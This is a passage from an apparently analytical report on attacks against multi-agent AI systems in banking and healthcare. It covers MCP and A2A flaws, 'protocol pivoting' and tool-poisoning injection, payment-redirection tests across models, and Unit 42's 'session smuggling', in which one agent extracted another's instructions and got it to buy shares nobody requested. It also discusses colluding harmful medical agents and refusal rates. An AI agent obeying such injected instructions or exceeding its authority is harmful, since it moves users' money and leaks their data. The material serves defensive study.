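Lotfi and colleagues classify both as denial-of-service weaknesses. A malicious remote agent could exploit the missing limit by asking a question and never accepting the answer.

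The bank can make up for the missing timeout fairly well on its own, which it can't do for identity loss. It can set a deadline that suits the work and, if the deadline passes, send a cancellation and hand the case to a person, even if the remote agent keeps working.

Delegation loops are harder for one party to prevent alone. The bank could attach a counter that falls by one at each hand-off and stops delegation at zero, but this fails if an agent drops the counter. A signed record of the delegation chain would let each agent check whether it was already listed.

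### The maintainers' response

Lotfi and colleagues sent A2A's maintainers proposed repairs for the two weaknesses they consider most severe, context injection and identity loss. They say the project's Technical Steering Committee is working with them on changes to the specification. They give no date for a corrected version and don't mention any response from the committee on the other nine weaknesses.

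A bank that uses version 1.0 therefore has to cover the gaps itself for now. It can ask the screening company in writing whether contexts have owners, and it can refuse to forward credentials along a chain.

### Gaps in the MCP specification

The MCP specification itself has flaws. Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis, done before the July 2026 version, that identified three weaknesses in the protocol's architecture.

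MCP has a weakness similar to A2A's unverified skills. A server declares its own capabilities, and MCP provides no independent proof that the declaration is accurate or that the server needs the access it claims. A tool described as a company-address search could also record every name that a bank looks up.

Another weakness concerns sampling, a built-in feature that lets a server ask the host's model to generate text, whereas usually the model calls the server. If the host doesn't authenticate where such a request came from, the server can use it for prompt injection by sending the model text that looks like a legitimate instruction.

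The last appears when one agent uses several servers. Suppose the credit-analysis agent is connected to the credit bureau and to a free address-search service. Both return text to the same model, so instructions in an address result could influence the model's requests to the bureau, even though the two services are not connected. The bureau has no reason to doubt these requests because they come from the bank's own client.

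The analysis proposes adding proof of capabilities and message authentication in a way that is compatible with older software. This would help against false declarations and disguised senders. It would help less with the address service, because an authenticated message can still contain a harmful instruction.

MCP has since changed considerably. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), which describes the release candidate for the July version, lists stricter authorization among the main changes. Authorization is useful for controlling who may call a server, but it does not ensure that the server itself is trustworthy.

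### The dispute over local connections

An MCP server can be a small program on the same computer as the agent, connected through "stdio", short for standard input and output. The host starts the program by running a command from its settings, then exchanges text with it, so anyone who can change that command can choose what the computer runs.

According to American Banker, the code Anthropic published passes the configured command straight to a highly privileged operating-system function. The system would run a command that deletes files just as it would run one that starts a credit-scoring tool. In April 2026, the security company OX Security called this an architectural flaw.

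OX demonstrated four types of attack and ran commands on six live production platforms. In one attack, hidden instructions on a web page led an AI coding tool to rewrite its own configuration and run the attacker's code. The findings led to ten entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Affected projects included LiteLLM, LangFlow and Flowise, which had used Anthropic's code and let user input reach the same function.

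According to OX, Anthropic says that the behaviour is "expected", the default is secure, and developers must keep untrusted input away from the command. The company has fixed related bugs, including a critical one in its MCP Inspector tool in June 2025, but declined to change this part of the underlying code. Its guidance is to ask users for consent and run servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage a program can do.

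Anthropic is right that stdio has to be able to start programs, because that is its purpose. If only the bank's administrators can edit the settings, stdio gives outsiders no additional access. The attacks worked because products let customers, web pages or agents influence the command, which is an implementation flaw in those products.

OX wants the shared code to accept only commands from an approved list, which would protect every product built on it. OX has a good argument too, because when several independent teams make the same dangerous mistake with the same code, a safer default would probably prevent more harm than another warning. The list would have to be strict, because if it allowed Python, an attacker could still do a great deal by choosing which Python program to run. A strict list would also break some legitimate servers.

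OX counted more than 150 million downloads of affected code and about 7,000 vulnerable servers reachable by the public, and estimated that there were up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. OX sells security products, so its estimate calls for caution, and neither the estimate nor the download count shows how many of these systems let an outsider reach the command.

A bank needs to know whether any agent can write to the file that contains these commands. The intake agent reads documents from strangers, so it should not have write access. The credit bureau's remote server doesn't use stdio, but a scoring tool on the bank's own computer might. American Banker names Grasshopper Bank in New York as an MCP user. JPMorganChase, Citi and BNY are preparing for agents but have not specified a protocol.

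### Open servers and unknown owners

Many exposed MCP servers don't require a login. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* reports a scan that found 1,862 servers with no authentication. Every server in a random sample responded without checking who sent the request. Anyone who found one of these servers could use the same tools and data as the agent it was meant for.

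This is a configuration flaw that the specification made easy, because MCP made authentication optional from the start. Each server's operator can fix it without waiting for a new version of the specification. The number doesn't measure how serious the exposure was, because a server that offers weather forecasts counts the same as one that gives access to customer accounts.

Banks also have to consider deliberately malicious servers. Between July and October 2026, OX examined 542,207 open-source components, including MCP servers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which hides instructions in a tool's description, and 16% contained code that ran as soon as someone installed or loaded the server. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss instructions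 written in plain English.

OX could identify a source owner for 70% of the MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages from npm, a large library of JavaScript code. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where a customer can't inspect the code or see when it changes. In 82% of cases, the first version OX observed was already malicious. That figure must refer to the flagged servers, because otherwise most MCP servers would be malicious.

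These findings suggest that the missing proof of capabilities matters in practice. A bank could approve an address-search tool on Monday and be using different code under the same name on Tuesday. The same could happen with any online service, but here the supplier's text becomes input to a model that can take actions.

### Instructions passed between trusted agents

Lotfi and colleagues list the combination of A2A and MCP as a subject for further study. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, has been testing such combinations on real organisations' systems. His method, which he calls "protocol pivoting", is to enter through one protocol and use the trust between agents to reach something available only through another.

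The attack begins when one agent reads a malicious instruction in content or a task and passes it to another agent as ordinary work. The second agent may obey a peer where it might have refused an outsider, much as in the tests by Lupinacci and colleagues. If it does, it calls an MCP server, which may hold passwords and have access to private systems.

In some of Mohiuddin's cases, the result was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to systems the attacker can't reach directly. For example, a planted instruction in the bakery's bank statement might pass from the intake agent to the credit-analysis agent, whose database tool then contacts the bank's internal payroll system. Infobae explains that this is difficult to detect because each agent may be doing exactly the job it was designed for.

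Two of the disclosures concern specific bugs that the developers have fixed. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) gives the bugs' identifiers and their severity scores on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| | Google MCP Toolbox for Databases | Rapid7 Bulk Export MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-14540 | CVE-2026-97228 |
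| Severity | 8 | 2.7 |
| Mistake | Followed web redirects to internal addresses without properly checking the destination | Let a caller insert data into a database-style query |
| Repair | Version 1.5.0 checks addresses against permitted ranges and blocks unsafe ones | Fixed in September 2026 |

Both are implementation flaws that Google and Rapid7 could fix without any change to MCP. Another MCP server that checked its inputs properly would not have had them. The scores rate the individual bugs, not how readily one agent obeys another, so Rapid7's low score is no evidence that trust between agents is a minor problem.

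The updates don't change that trust. An agent that forwards a stranger's instruction will probably still do so after the updates, and the next server in the chain may have a different bug. Antipov concludes that developers should treat messages from other agents as untrusted input and require separate authorization for sensitive actions.

*ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, another Russian-language report, lists JPMorgan Chase among the organisations on whose systems Mohiuddin demonstrated such attacks. The others include the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. Infobae also names the bank, but neither report describes the system involved, the data the attack could reach or the bank's response. "Systems connected with" JPMorgan could mean software that the bank published for others to use, an internal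 test or a live service. The reports don't show that anyone could reach customers' accounts.

Markus Vervier, a researcher at the security company X41 D-Sec, objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. His case is strong because the attack starts with an injected instruction, and the CORBA experiments had already shown that agents can pass such instructions to one another. A single hijacked agent with access to Google's tool could presumably have triggered the same redirect.

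Mohiuddin's term is still useful for describing where the damage occurs. A bank that thinks only of prompt injection may focus entirely on filtering what the intake agent reads. In his attacks, the harmful request reaches the internal system several steps later, through an MCP server. Google's fix shows that a simple check on the destination address can stop the request there, even if every agent has been fooled.

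## Finance: reported weaknesses and the duties that apply

Checking where a request is going matters even more when the request moves money, because the payment may be impossible to reverse. Suppose the bank approves the bakery's loan and the owner tells a purchasing agent to buy the ovens. The seller needs proof that she authorised the purchase, and the agent needs a reliable way to learn which account to pay.

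### How agents pay

Several new protocols address this. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026), a study from Ariel University in Israel, describes one of them, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses three signed documents called mandates. For the ovens, an intent mandate would record what the owner wants, a cart mandate the goods and the price, and a payment mandate the authorisation to pay. An auditor can follow the mandates from her instruction to the payment.

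The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started, lets an agent pay for something, such as a credit report, within an ordinary web request. The server replies to the request with HTTP code 402, "Payment Required", and payment instructions. The agent pays and sends the request again. HTTP codes in the 400s indicate errors, and an agent can clear this one by spending money, so an orchestrator that tries hard to clear errors needs a spending limit.

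*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents in commerce and payments, compares eight protocols and interfaces and finds that none covers all five areas it examines: agent integrity, payment authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. Its comparison table also includes the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo.

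| Protocol | How it controls a payment | What it records | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Separates the stated intent from the payment, so software can compare them | Payment logs | No widely adopted reference implementation |
| x402 | Authorises each request | Request logs | Early use, not yet standardised |
| MPP | Can tie the payment to the exact content of the request | Receipts and logs | In live use on Tempo |

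Mao and colleagues consider the records from x402 and MPP not detailed enough for full regulatory compliance, because regulators also want to know why an agent paid.

The review lists 12 ways a weakness in one part of a system can harm another. The researchers found them by checking, for each pair of layers, such as tools and settlement, whether a compromise of one could bypass the other's defences and harm it. They rate four as the most immediate risks: injected text that triggers a payment, false data that corrupts a decision, a tool that changes a payment after the agent has decided correctly, and a tampered plug-in.

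Another of the 12 works more slowly. If a bank reviews payments above 10,000 dollars, an agent could agree to four payments of 9,000 dollars instead of one of 36,000. Each payment is below the review threshold, so a check that covers only one payment at a time would let them all through. The bank has to add up payments across all its agents to notice the pattern.

The review counts confirmed incidents, laboratory demonstrations and experiments as direct support, so its list doesn't show which of the 12 weaknesses have cost anyone money. Mao and colleagues call two of the 12 speculative.

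### Flaws that no model can refuse

Louck examined AP2's sample code, CoralOS (a server that coordinates agents and pays them through a blockchain), and Fetch.ai's uAgents (a framework for agents that find one another through a registry). Louck reports 33 vulnerabilities, 14 of them in AP2. One of the 33 combines three others, which leaves 32 separate flaws.

The study divides attacks by whether the choice of model matters. Let Pr[*A*(*P*, *L*) = 1] be the probability that attack *A* succeeds on platform *P* when its agents run on model *L*. Then

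- *A* is structural if, for every *L*, an attacker can carry it out so that Pr[*A*(*P*, *L*) = 1] = 1.
- *A* is semantic if Pr[*A*(*P*, *L*) = 1] depends on *L*.

CoralOS requests a payment address from a partner's server and accepts whatever the server returns. In one structural attack, a malicious server can return the attacker's address. No model evaluates the address, so a better model would not prevent the payment.

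Another flaw lets someone spend the same payment token twice. The software checks that the token is unused and then marks it as used, but two requests can both pass the check before either marks it. Double payment never succeeded with a single worker process, but with two it succeeded in 30% of trials when the gap between checking and marking was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57% when the gap was 2 milliseconds. An attacker who synchronises the requests succeeds every time.

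One of the flaws doesn't need an attacker. When an agent first starts, the Fetch.ai software creates two different wallet keys, uses one and saves the other. After a restart, the agent loads the saved key and loses access to any money sent to its first address.

The study's abstract reports a 100% success rate "wherever live-measured", but only one of the 14 AP2 flaws was tested against a running server. The other 13 come from reading the code. Three of the 14 exist only in the Python version of the sample code, eight are in both versions, and three are gaps in the specification itself. One of these gaps means that limits on who may receive a payment are not enforced.

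Louck also describes the platforms as production systems that handle real money, which is hard to reconcile with Mao and colleagues' finding that AP2 has no widely adopted implementation. The flaws are worth fixing because developers copy sample code, but finding them in sample code doesn't show that any live payment service has them. Google's bug-reward programme declined the AP2 reports because of the tier it assigned them. CoralOS has fixed one of its 11 flaws in a newer version.

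### When the model does matter

Louck tested one semantic attack on eight models. In the attack, the agent read a payment service description containing an instruction to send the money to the attacker's address, with a justification such as compliance.

| Model | Trials in which it chose the attacker's address |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
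| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

The differences are large enough to matter when a bank chooses a model. Price is a poor guide, since Claude 3 Haiku is a small, cheap model. Louck attributes the differences to safety training rather than size. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because it compared finished products without varying their training.

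The 1,440 trials also provide less information than 1,440 independent trials would, because each model was tested with only three wordings of the attack, and a third of the trials ran at a setting where a model gives nearly the same answer each time. The reported averages are also slightly inconsistent. The success rates for the three wordings range from 48% to 56%, while the rates for the eight models average about 47%.

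### A research assistant that buys shares

In October 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, demonstrated how one A2A agent can misuse a conversation with another. In the demonstration, a user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant delegated the task to a research assistant that the researchers had made malicious.

In one demonstration, the research assistant asked the financial assistant a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, the research assistant sent further "requirements" for the task, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. Both times the research assistant then delivered the news summary, which is all the user would have seen in an ordinary chat window.

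Unit 42 calls this "agent session smuggling" and doesn't consider it a flaw in A2A. The attack exploits agents' freedom to ask each other questions, which also let the screening agent request Jane Smith's former name. A financial assistant can't refuse every question from its peers, but the one in this attack had no good reason to connect a request for news with permission to trade.

The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 gives no success rate. The trading demonstration also assumes that the attacker already knows which tools the assistant has. In an earlier report, Palo Alto Networks (2025) described its attacks on a demonstration stock-advice system and warned that an unprotected code interpreter can give an attacker access to the computer it runs on.

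### What the finance benchmarks leave out

Mao and colleagues find existing benchmarks weak for financial work. General security tests such as AgentDojo omit attacks specific to finance. Two newer financial test sets, TraderBench and CAIA, have more realistic adversaries but don't fully cover compliance or trust between agents. According to Louck, none of AgentDojo's 949 scenarios in banking, travel and office work targets a payment protocol.

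Louck's benchmark, AIP-Bench, replaces the usual model judge with fixed checks, such as whether the attacker's address appears in the payment request. This makes results easy to repeat and prevents an attacker from persuading the judge to change its verdict. But nearly all of its live tests run on CoralOS. Finance Agent, the test set on which groups of agents beat a single agent, measures analysis, not whether an agent stays within its authority.

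A bank would want to measure other things too, such as how often a refusal is preserved in the hand-off to the decision agent, or how often a customer-service agent reveals confidential information. For now, it will have to build those tests itself.

### Demonstrations and losses

No customer lost money in any of these studies. Louck ran three attacks in sequence and describes the result as financial theft, but used throwaway wallets on a test network and moved no real funds. Unit 42 had not seen session smuggling outside its own tests. The disclosure that names JPMorgan Chase doesn't show that anyone reached customers' accounts.

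Reports of real events are vaguer. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the security company CrowdStrike believes someone in China probably used AI agents to hack South Korean banks. The attacker ran those agents, so the case shows little about the weaknesses of agents that banks run. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* mentions that American lawmakers were concerned about reports that outside agents had acted without authorisation in consumers' bank accounts, but it gives no cases or amounts.

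Banks have little reason to publicise losses caused by multi-agent systems, and a loan that a group of agents wrongly approved may look like an ordinary bad loan. The lack of confirmed losses is therefore only weak evidence that they haven't happened.

### Why one refusal message isn't enough

When an American lender turns down the bakery, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, governs what the lender tells the owner. The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision, and applicants who are turned down are entitled to the specific main reasons. A business with annual revenue of $1 million or less, like the bakery, gets much the same protection as a consumer, although the lender may notify the business orally.

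The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered. Neither "Our system could not process your application" nor a plausible credit reason that a model composed afterwards meets this requirement. If the screening agent refused because of a classifier error, there is no credit reason to give, and the bank still has to finish the check within the original 30 days.

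Banks have the opposite duty with suspicious-activity reports, which they must keep confidential. An American bank that suspects money laundering or certain other crimes must report it to the government, and federal rules forbid the bank to disclose the report or any information that would reveal it exists. For national banks, section 21.11 of the OCC's regulations extends the ban to directors, employees and "agents", which here means people and firms that act for the bank. A bank would probably not be able to defend a leak by arguing that an AI agent was responsible.

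Suppose the bank finds that somebody altered the bakery's bank statement, reports it and declines the loan. If the system sends everyone the same explanation, a detailed one may reveal the report to the owner, and a vague one won't give her the reasons she is entitled to. The secrecy rule doesn't cover the underlying facts, so if the bank declined the loan because it couldn't verify her income, it can tell her that. The regulation's sample form lists this reason.

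Evasive wording can also give a report away. Imagine that a bank declines 10,000 applicants, has reported 100 of them, and sends those 100 an unusually vague letter. If only 50 others get the same letter, two thirds of the people who receive it have a report against them. To avoid this, the wording *w* should depend on the credit reasons *r* and not on whether a report exists:

P(*w* | *r*, report) = P(*w* | *r*, no report).

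The agent that drafts the letter should never receive information that a report exists. This is harder to guarantee when agents share memory or when a model explains its refusals in prose. An explanation such as "I can't continue because this account is under investigation" is useful to a compliance officer but may be unlawful in a message to the customer.

### American guidance on models and agents

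In April 2026, American banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance may therefore cover the model that produced the bakery's credit score, but it does not cover the agent that chose which turnover to enter.

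The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for examining banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* lists the framework's six pillars as purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The framework guides examiners and places no new requirements on banks.

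It ranks uses by their consequences rather than by how advanced the technology is. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the next. The bakery's bank has a loan officer make the decision, so its use of AI would probably be in the second-highest tier. If the bank let the decision agent approve loans alone, that use would move to the highest tier. Examiners may also consider whether the bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for a notice of denial.

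Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough when its supplier can change the model or its prompts. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions.

The phrase "no new requirements" should give banks little reassurance, because examiners were already asking about these subjects. *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June Reuters report carried by CNA, describes questions about lending, sanctions screening, subcontractors and "kill switches". By October, Reuters' sources said examiners were asking whether banks could track and audit their agents' decisions.

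The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates brokers, and its rules would apply to any broker that deployed an assistant like the one Unit 42 tricked into buying shares. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that the rules are technology-neutral and that FINRA's report discusses the risks of agents for the first time. FINRA also urged firms to log prompts and outputs, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. To show how the share purchase happened, those logs would have to include the messages between the two assistants, because the user's prompt asked only for news.

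### Suppliers and outages

A bank can't pass its responsibility to the company that runs its screening agent. American regulators stated in their 2023 guidance on third parties that using them "does not diminish" a bank's responsibility, according to American Banker's coverage of the stdio dispute. American banks must also notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. An attack that freezes all loan processing could qualify even if nobody steals any data.

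The European Union's rules are more detailed. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, has applied since 17 January 2025. Article 28 leaves a financial firm fully responsible when it uses outside technology companies, and requires it to keep a register of its contracts with them. If a service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to include rights of access, inspection and audit. The bank could use these rights to check the work A2A lets the screening company keep hidden.

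DORA also requires firms to report major incidents. The initial report is due within four hours of the firm classifying an incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. If a bank takes a week to discover that its agents' "refusals" were an attack, it will find it hard to show when it became aware of the incident and so when the 24 hours began.

American Banker cites October 2025 minutes of the Bank of England's AI consortium, which mention MCP and warn that new protocols could spread flawed updates faster across connected systems.

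### The AI Act and Singapore's guidelines

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classes AI that assesses the creditworthiness of natural persons as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. An agent that assesses a limited company for a loan falls outside this wording, but one that scores the bakery's owners from their personal credit files may fall within it.

High-risk systems must record events automatically and allow effective human oversight. Firms that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, they now start on 2 August 2028.

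European applicants still have some protection during the delay. DORA already applies to the bank, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises DBS, published draft guidelines on AI risk management for consultation in November 2025. Unlike the American guidance on model risk, the draft explicitly includes AI agents. Under the draft, financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it, and apply controls in proportion. Such guidelines aren't law in Singapore, but the authority can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it judges the firm's risk.

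### Reconstructing the bakery's wrong approval

Suppose the loan officer approved the bakery's loan on the decision agent's recommendation, and an examiner opens the file a year later. The file contains both of the earlier errors, the turnover misread as 910,000 dollars instead of 410,000 and the screening refusal that became an empty list. The examiner would need these entries:

| Log entry | What it contains here | What the examiner learns |
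|---|---|---|
| Extraction from a document | A copy of the bank statement, the page, and the figure 910,000 | The intake agent misread the page |
| Request to the screening agent | The exact message, with both owners' names | The bank asked for the right check |
| Final A2A task, as received | `TASK_STATE_REJECTED`, "Unable to process" | Nobody screened the owners |
| Form sent to the decision agent | An empty list and "Screening: nothing returned" | The orchestrator lost the refusal |
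| Each model call | Full input and output, instructions in force, and the model that answered | The decision agent's draft followed from what it received |
| Guardrail verdicts | Allowed, blocked, or a default after a timeout | Whether a check ran or merely expired |
| Human approval | The officer's name, the time, and the screen she saw | Whether she could have noticed |
| Release of the money | Amount, account, and the login that authorised it | Who was paid, and on whose authority |

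The examiner can work backwards from the approval. The loan officer's screen showed "No sanctions match", and the decision agent's input contained an empty list. The A2A task from the screening company contains a rejection. The refusal therefore disappeared between the task and the form, which only the orchestrator handled. Tracing the turnover requires a separate search, from the credit analysis back to the bank statement.

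The original task and the bank statement are the most important of these entries. Without the task, the empty list looks like a clean screening result, and the examiner might never find the error. The examiner also needs the bank statement, or they might blame the credit-analysis agent for the intake agent's mistake.

What the officer saw on her screen is easy to overlook, but it matters for judging her fairly. According to Steptoe, one factor in the OCC's framework is whether the people overseeing an AI system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. An officer who saw only "No sanctions match" had the authority but not the information, and she would be blamed if the log recorded only her click.

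Mao and colleagues also propose recording the reasoning that led to a transaction. This can help, but a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. The exact inputs are better evidence because the examiner can check them against documents.

The bank also has to show that nobody has changed the log. A common method stores with each entry *eᵢ* a short fingerprint *hᵢ* that also depends on the previous one:

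*hᵢ* = *H*(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ*₋₁),

where *H* is a function whose output changes if its input changes at all. Anyone who later edits an entry breaks every fingerprint after it, provided that the bank keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the editor can't reach. The method protects a false entry just as well as a true one, so "nothing returned" would pass the test perfectly.

Logs also create risks. In Louck's test of CoralOS, an agent's secret login code appeared in the server's log within 138 milliseconds of the start of a session, and anyone who could read the log could take over the session. The bank should record which login an agent used but never the code itself. It also has to keep any mention of a suspicious-activity report in a separate, restricted record, or an employee who opens the log to answer the owner's complaint could find it there.

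Firms have to keep the entries long enough for them to be useful. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of business credit applications for 12 months in most cases, and American sanctions rules require firms to keep records of the transactions they cover for ten years. If a bank deletes its agents' messages after 90 days to save storage, it would still have a record of the approval but would lose the message rejecting it, which should have prevented the approval.

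Even a complete log at the bank wouldn't show why the screening agent refused, because only the screening company kept the classifier's category and explanation. The bank needs a contract that requires the company to keep those records for as long as the bank keeps its own and to hand them over when an examiner asks.

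## Healthcare: reported weaknesses and the duties that apply

A bank can often correct a wrong decision with money, even a year later, but money may not undo the harm to a patient who took the wrong drug or waited too long for the right treatment. Researchers have measured both errors in medical agents, using invented patients or test copies of record systems. None of these tests took place in working hospitals or insurance companies, so the percentages in this section aren't rates of harm to real people.

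### Harmful members of a medical team

In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) placed one harmful agent in each team of five, all running on GPT-4o. They instructed it to invent citations, evidence and professional agreement. The teams answered requests from a collection of 5,000 on subjects such as medication misuse and medical fraud. Physicians had selected the requests, and language models had reworded them to hide their intent. Another model scored the responses from 0 to 90 against the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

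| Arrangement | Safety score without the harmful agent | Safety score with it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 82.8 | 80.6 | 2.7% |
| Layers, each feeding the next | 77.8 | 74.3 | 4.5% |
| Centralised, with a leader | 75.6 | 71.8 | 5.0% |
| Shared message pool | 76.2 | 68.9 | 9.6% |

The paper reports a 3.6% drop for the centralised team, but the drop calculated from its scores is 5.0%. Even with a harmful member, the decentralised team scored higher than the 74.0 averaged by a single GPT-4o agent with no bad influence. The team with the shared pool fell well below 74.0.

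The scoring makes some of these comparisons doubtful. The model graded only the leader's verdict or the final summary in the centralised and layered teams, but it graded the whole discussion in the decentralised and shared-pool teams, presumably including what the harmful agent wrote. The gap between the decentralised and shared-pool teams is easier to trust because the model graded both the same way.

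Longer discussions helped the harmful agent in the centralised team, where the drop in score grew to 18.7% after three rounds. In the decentralised team, the drop stayed at 2% to 3%. Adding a monitoring agent, which gave each member a ten-item personality test and then watched what that member wrote, brought every arrangement back to within 3% of its original score. This is encouraging, but an agent with openly malicious instructions may be easier to spot than one that is simply wrong.

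In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) had four harmful assistants recommend the same wrong treatment to a single "AI doctor" running on Llama 3.3 70B, for 50 questions about common illnesses. For high blood pressure, for example, all four recommended hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, over the standard drug lisinopril. The doctor gave a wrong prescription every time when a fixed rule made it accept the majority view. Without that rule, it was wrong 98% of the time, both when its instructions told it to respect the majority and when they didn't mention the majority.

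These figures probably overstate the effect of collusion. The 100% follows from the instruction to follow the majority. The study also counted any departure from the guideline's drug, dose or frequency as harmful, and the doctor without that instruction sometimes named the right drug at the wrong dose. In a smaller trial with only two hostile assistants, this doctor still failed while the majority-following one did not, so the assistants probably did not cause all of its mistakes.

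A separate agent that checked each prescription against clinical guidelines corrected all 50. Bashir and colleagues also used guidelines to decide which answers were correct, so the perfect score doesn't show how such a checker would handle a patient with three illnesses whose guidelines conflict.

### Altered questions and hidden instructions

An attacker doesn't need to control one of the agents. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) altered simulated patients' messages on their way to the model, much as the Agent-in-the-Middle attack alters messages between agents. Some alterations steered the model towards a product, such as red ginseng for a cancer patient. Others added invented research that favoured a dangerous drug.

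| Model | Attacks that produced unsafe advice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 5 |

The first three models, all small, faced 12 scenarios three times each. The three larger models, tested in October 2025, faced only one. In it, a pregnant woman asks for help with nausea, and the attacker tries to make the model recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. Without the attack, none of the larger models recommended it. Fifteen trials of one scenario can't give a precise success rate for the attack, but they show that the larger models were vulnerable.

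Asking the model a follow-up question about safety was a weak safeguard. In the main experiment, the patient asked one after receiving the recommendation, and 75 of the 108 attacked conversations still contained the unsafe advice one turn later. Even without an attack, 10 of 36 conversations in the opioid scenarios ended with mildly inappropriate recommendations.

Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which resisted Louck's payment attack in every trial, gave unsafe advice in most or all trials here. The attacks differed, but a hospital shouldn't take a bank's security test as evidence that a model will give safe medical advice.

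Instructions can also be hidden in a patient's file. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists images, file metadata and invisible characters among the places they can be hidden. A doctor looking at a scan that contains hidden instructions may see nothing unusual. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) warns that clinically worded text in a collection of reference documents can influence treatment decisions.

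### Agents that can open patient records

An injected instruction can do more when the agent that reads it has access to medical records. *PhysicianBench* (2026) connects agents to a test server that uses FHIR, the standard that major American record systems use to exchange data. The agents can read laboratory results, medication orders and clinical notes, and can also order drugs, make referrals and send messages to patients. If a hospital gave one agent all these tools, an agent that followed a hidden instruction in a referral letter could order a drug with a single tool call.

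That danger is an inference from the tools, because *PhysicianBench* measures clinical skill, not resistance to attack. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* also argues from principle when it warns that a poorly secured model could reveal a list of patients with HIV. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that help patients obtain care, counts releasing records to the wrong party among the actions an agent can't reverse.

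Agents can also miss data that is in the record. In *FHIR-AgentBench*, Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025) gave agents 2,931 clinical questions about real patient records and found that retrieving the right data from FHIR's complex structure was itself difficult. An agent that reports "no record found" may therefore have searched in the wrong place.

### Legitimate requests that stall

Most medical models rarely refuse ordinary clinical questions, although Claude Fable 5's refusals of questions about diagnosing rare diseases are a striking exception. Average refusal rates can also hide differences between patients who speak different languages. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused none of the open-ended questions in English or German, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The difference is small, since each language had 400 answers and this amounts to six refusals in Swahili and eight in Zulu. *CLINIC*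 (2025) tests whether alarming words also cause refusals by putting them into safe questions, for example about opioids in palliative care.

Agents have much more trouble with paperwork. American insurers require approval, called prior authorization, before they pay for many treatments. An agent that handles these requests has to submit complete ones and stop when something is missing.

For *Hard to Halt* (2026), Nie, Chung and colleagues built a simulated insurer's website and 836 artificial patient records. Some records contained errors that should have stopped an AI agent from requesting genetic sequencing. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 95% and 94% of their tasks but almost never withheld a faulty request. Yet Gemini 3 Pro identified 91% of the problems when asked directly about the faulty records, without having to operate the website. Gemini 3 Flash withheld 17% of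 the faulty requests, perhaps partly because it completed only 56% of its tasks.

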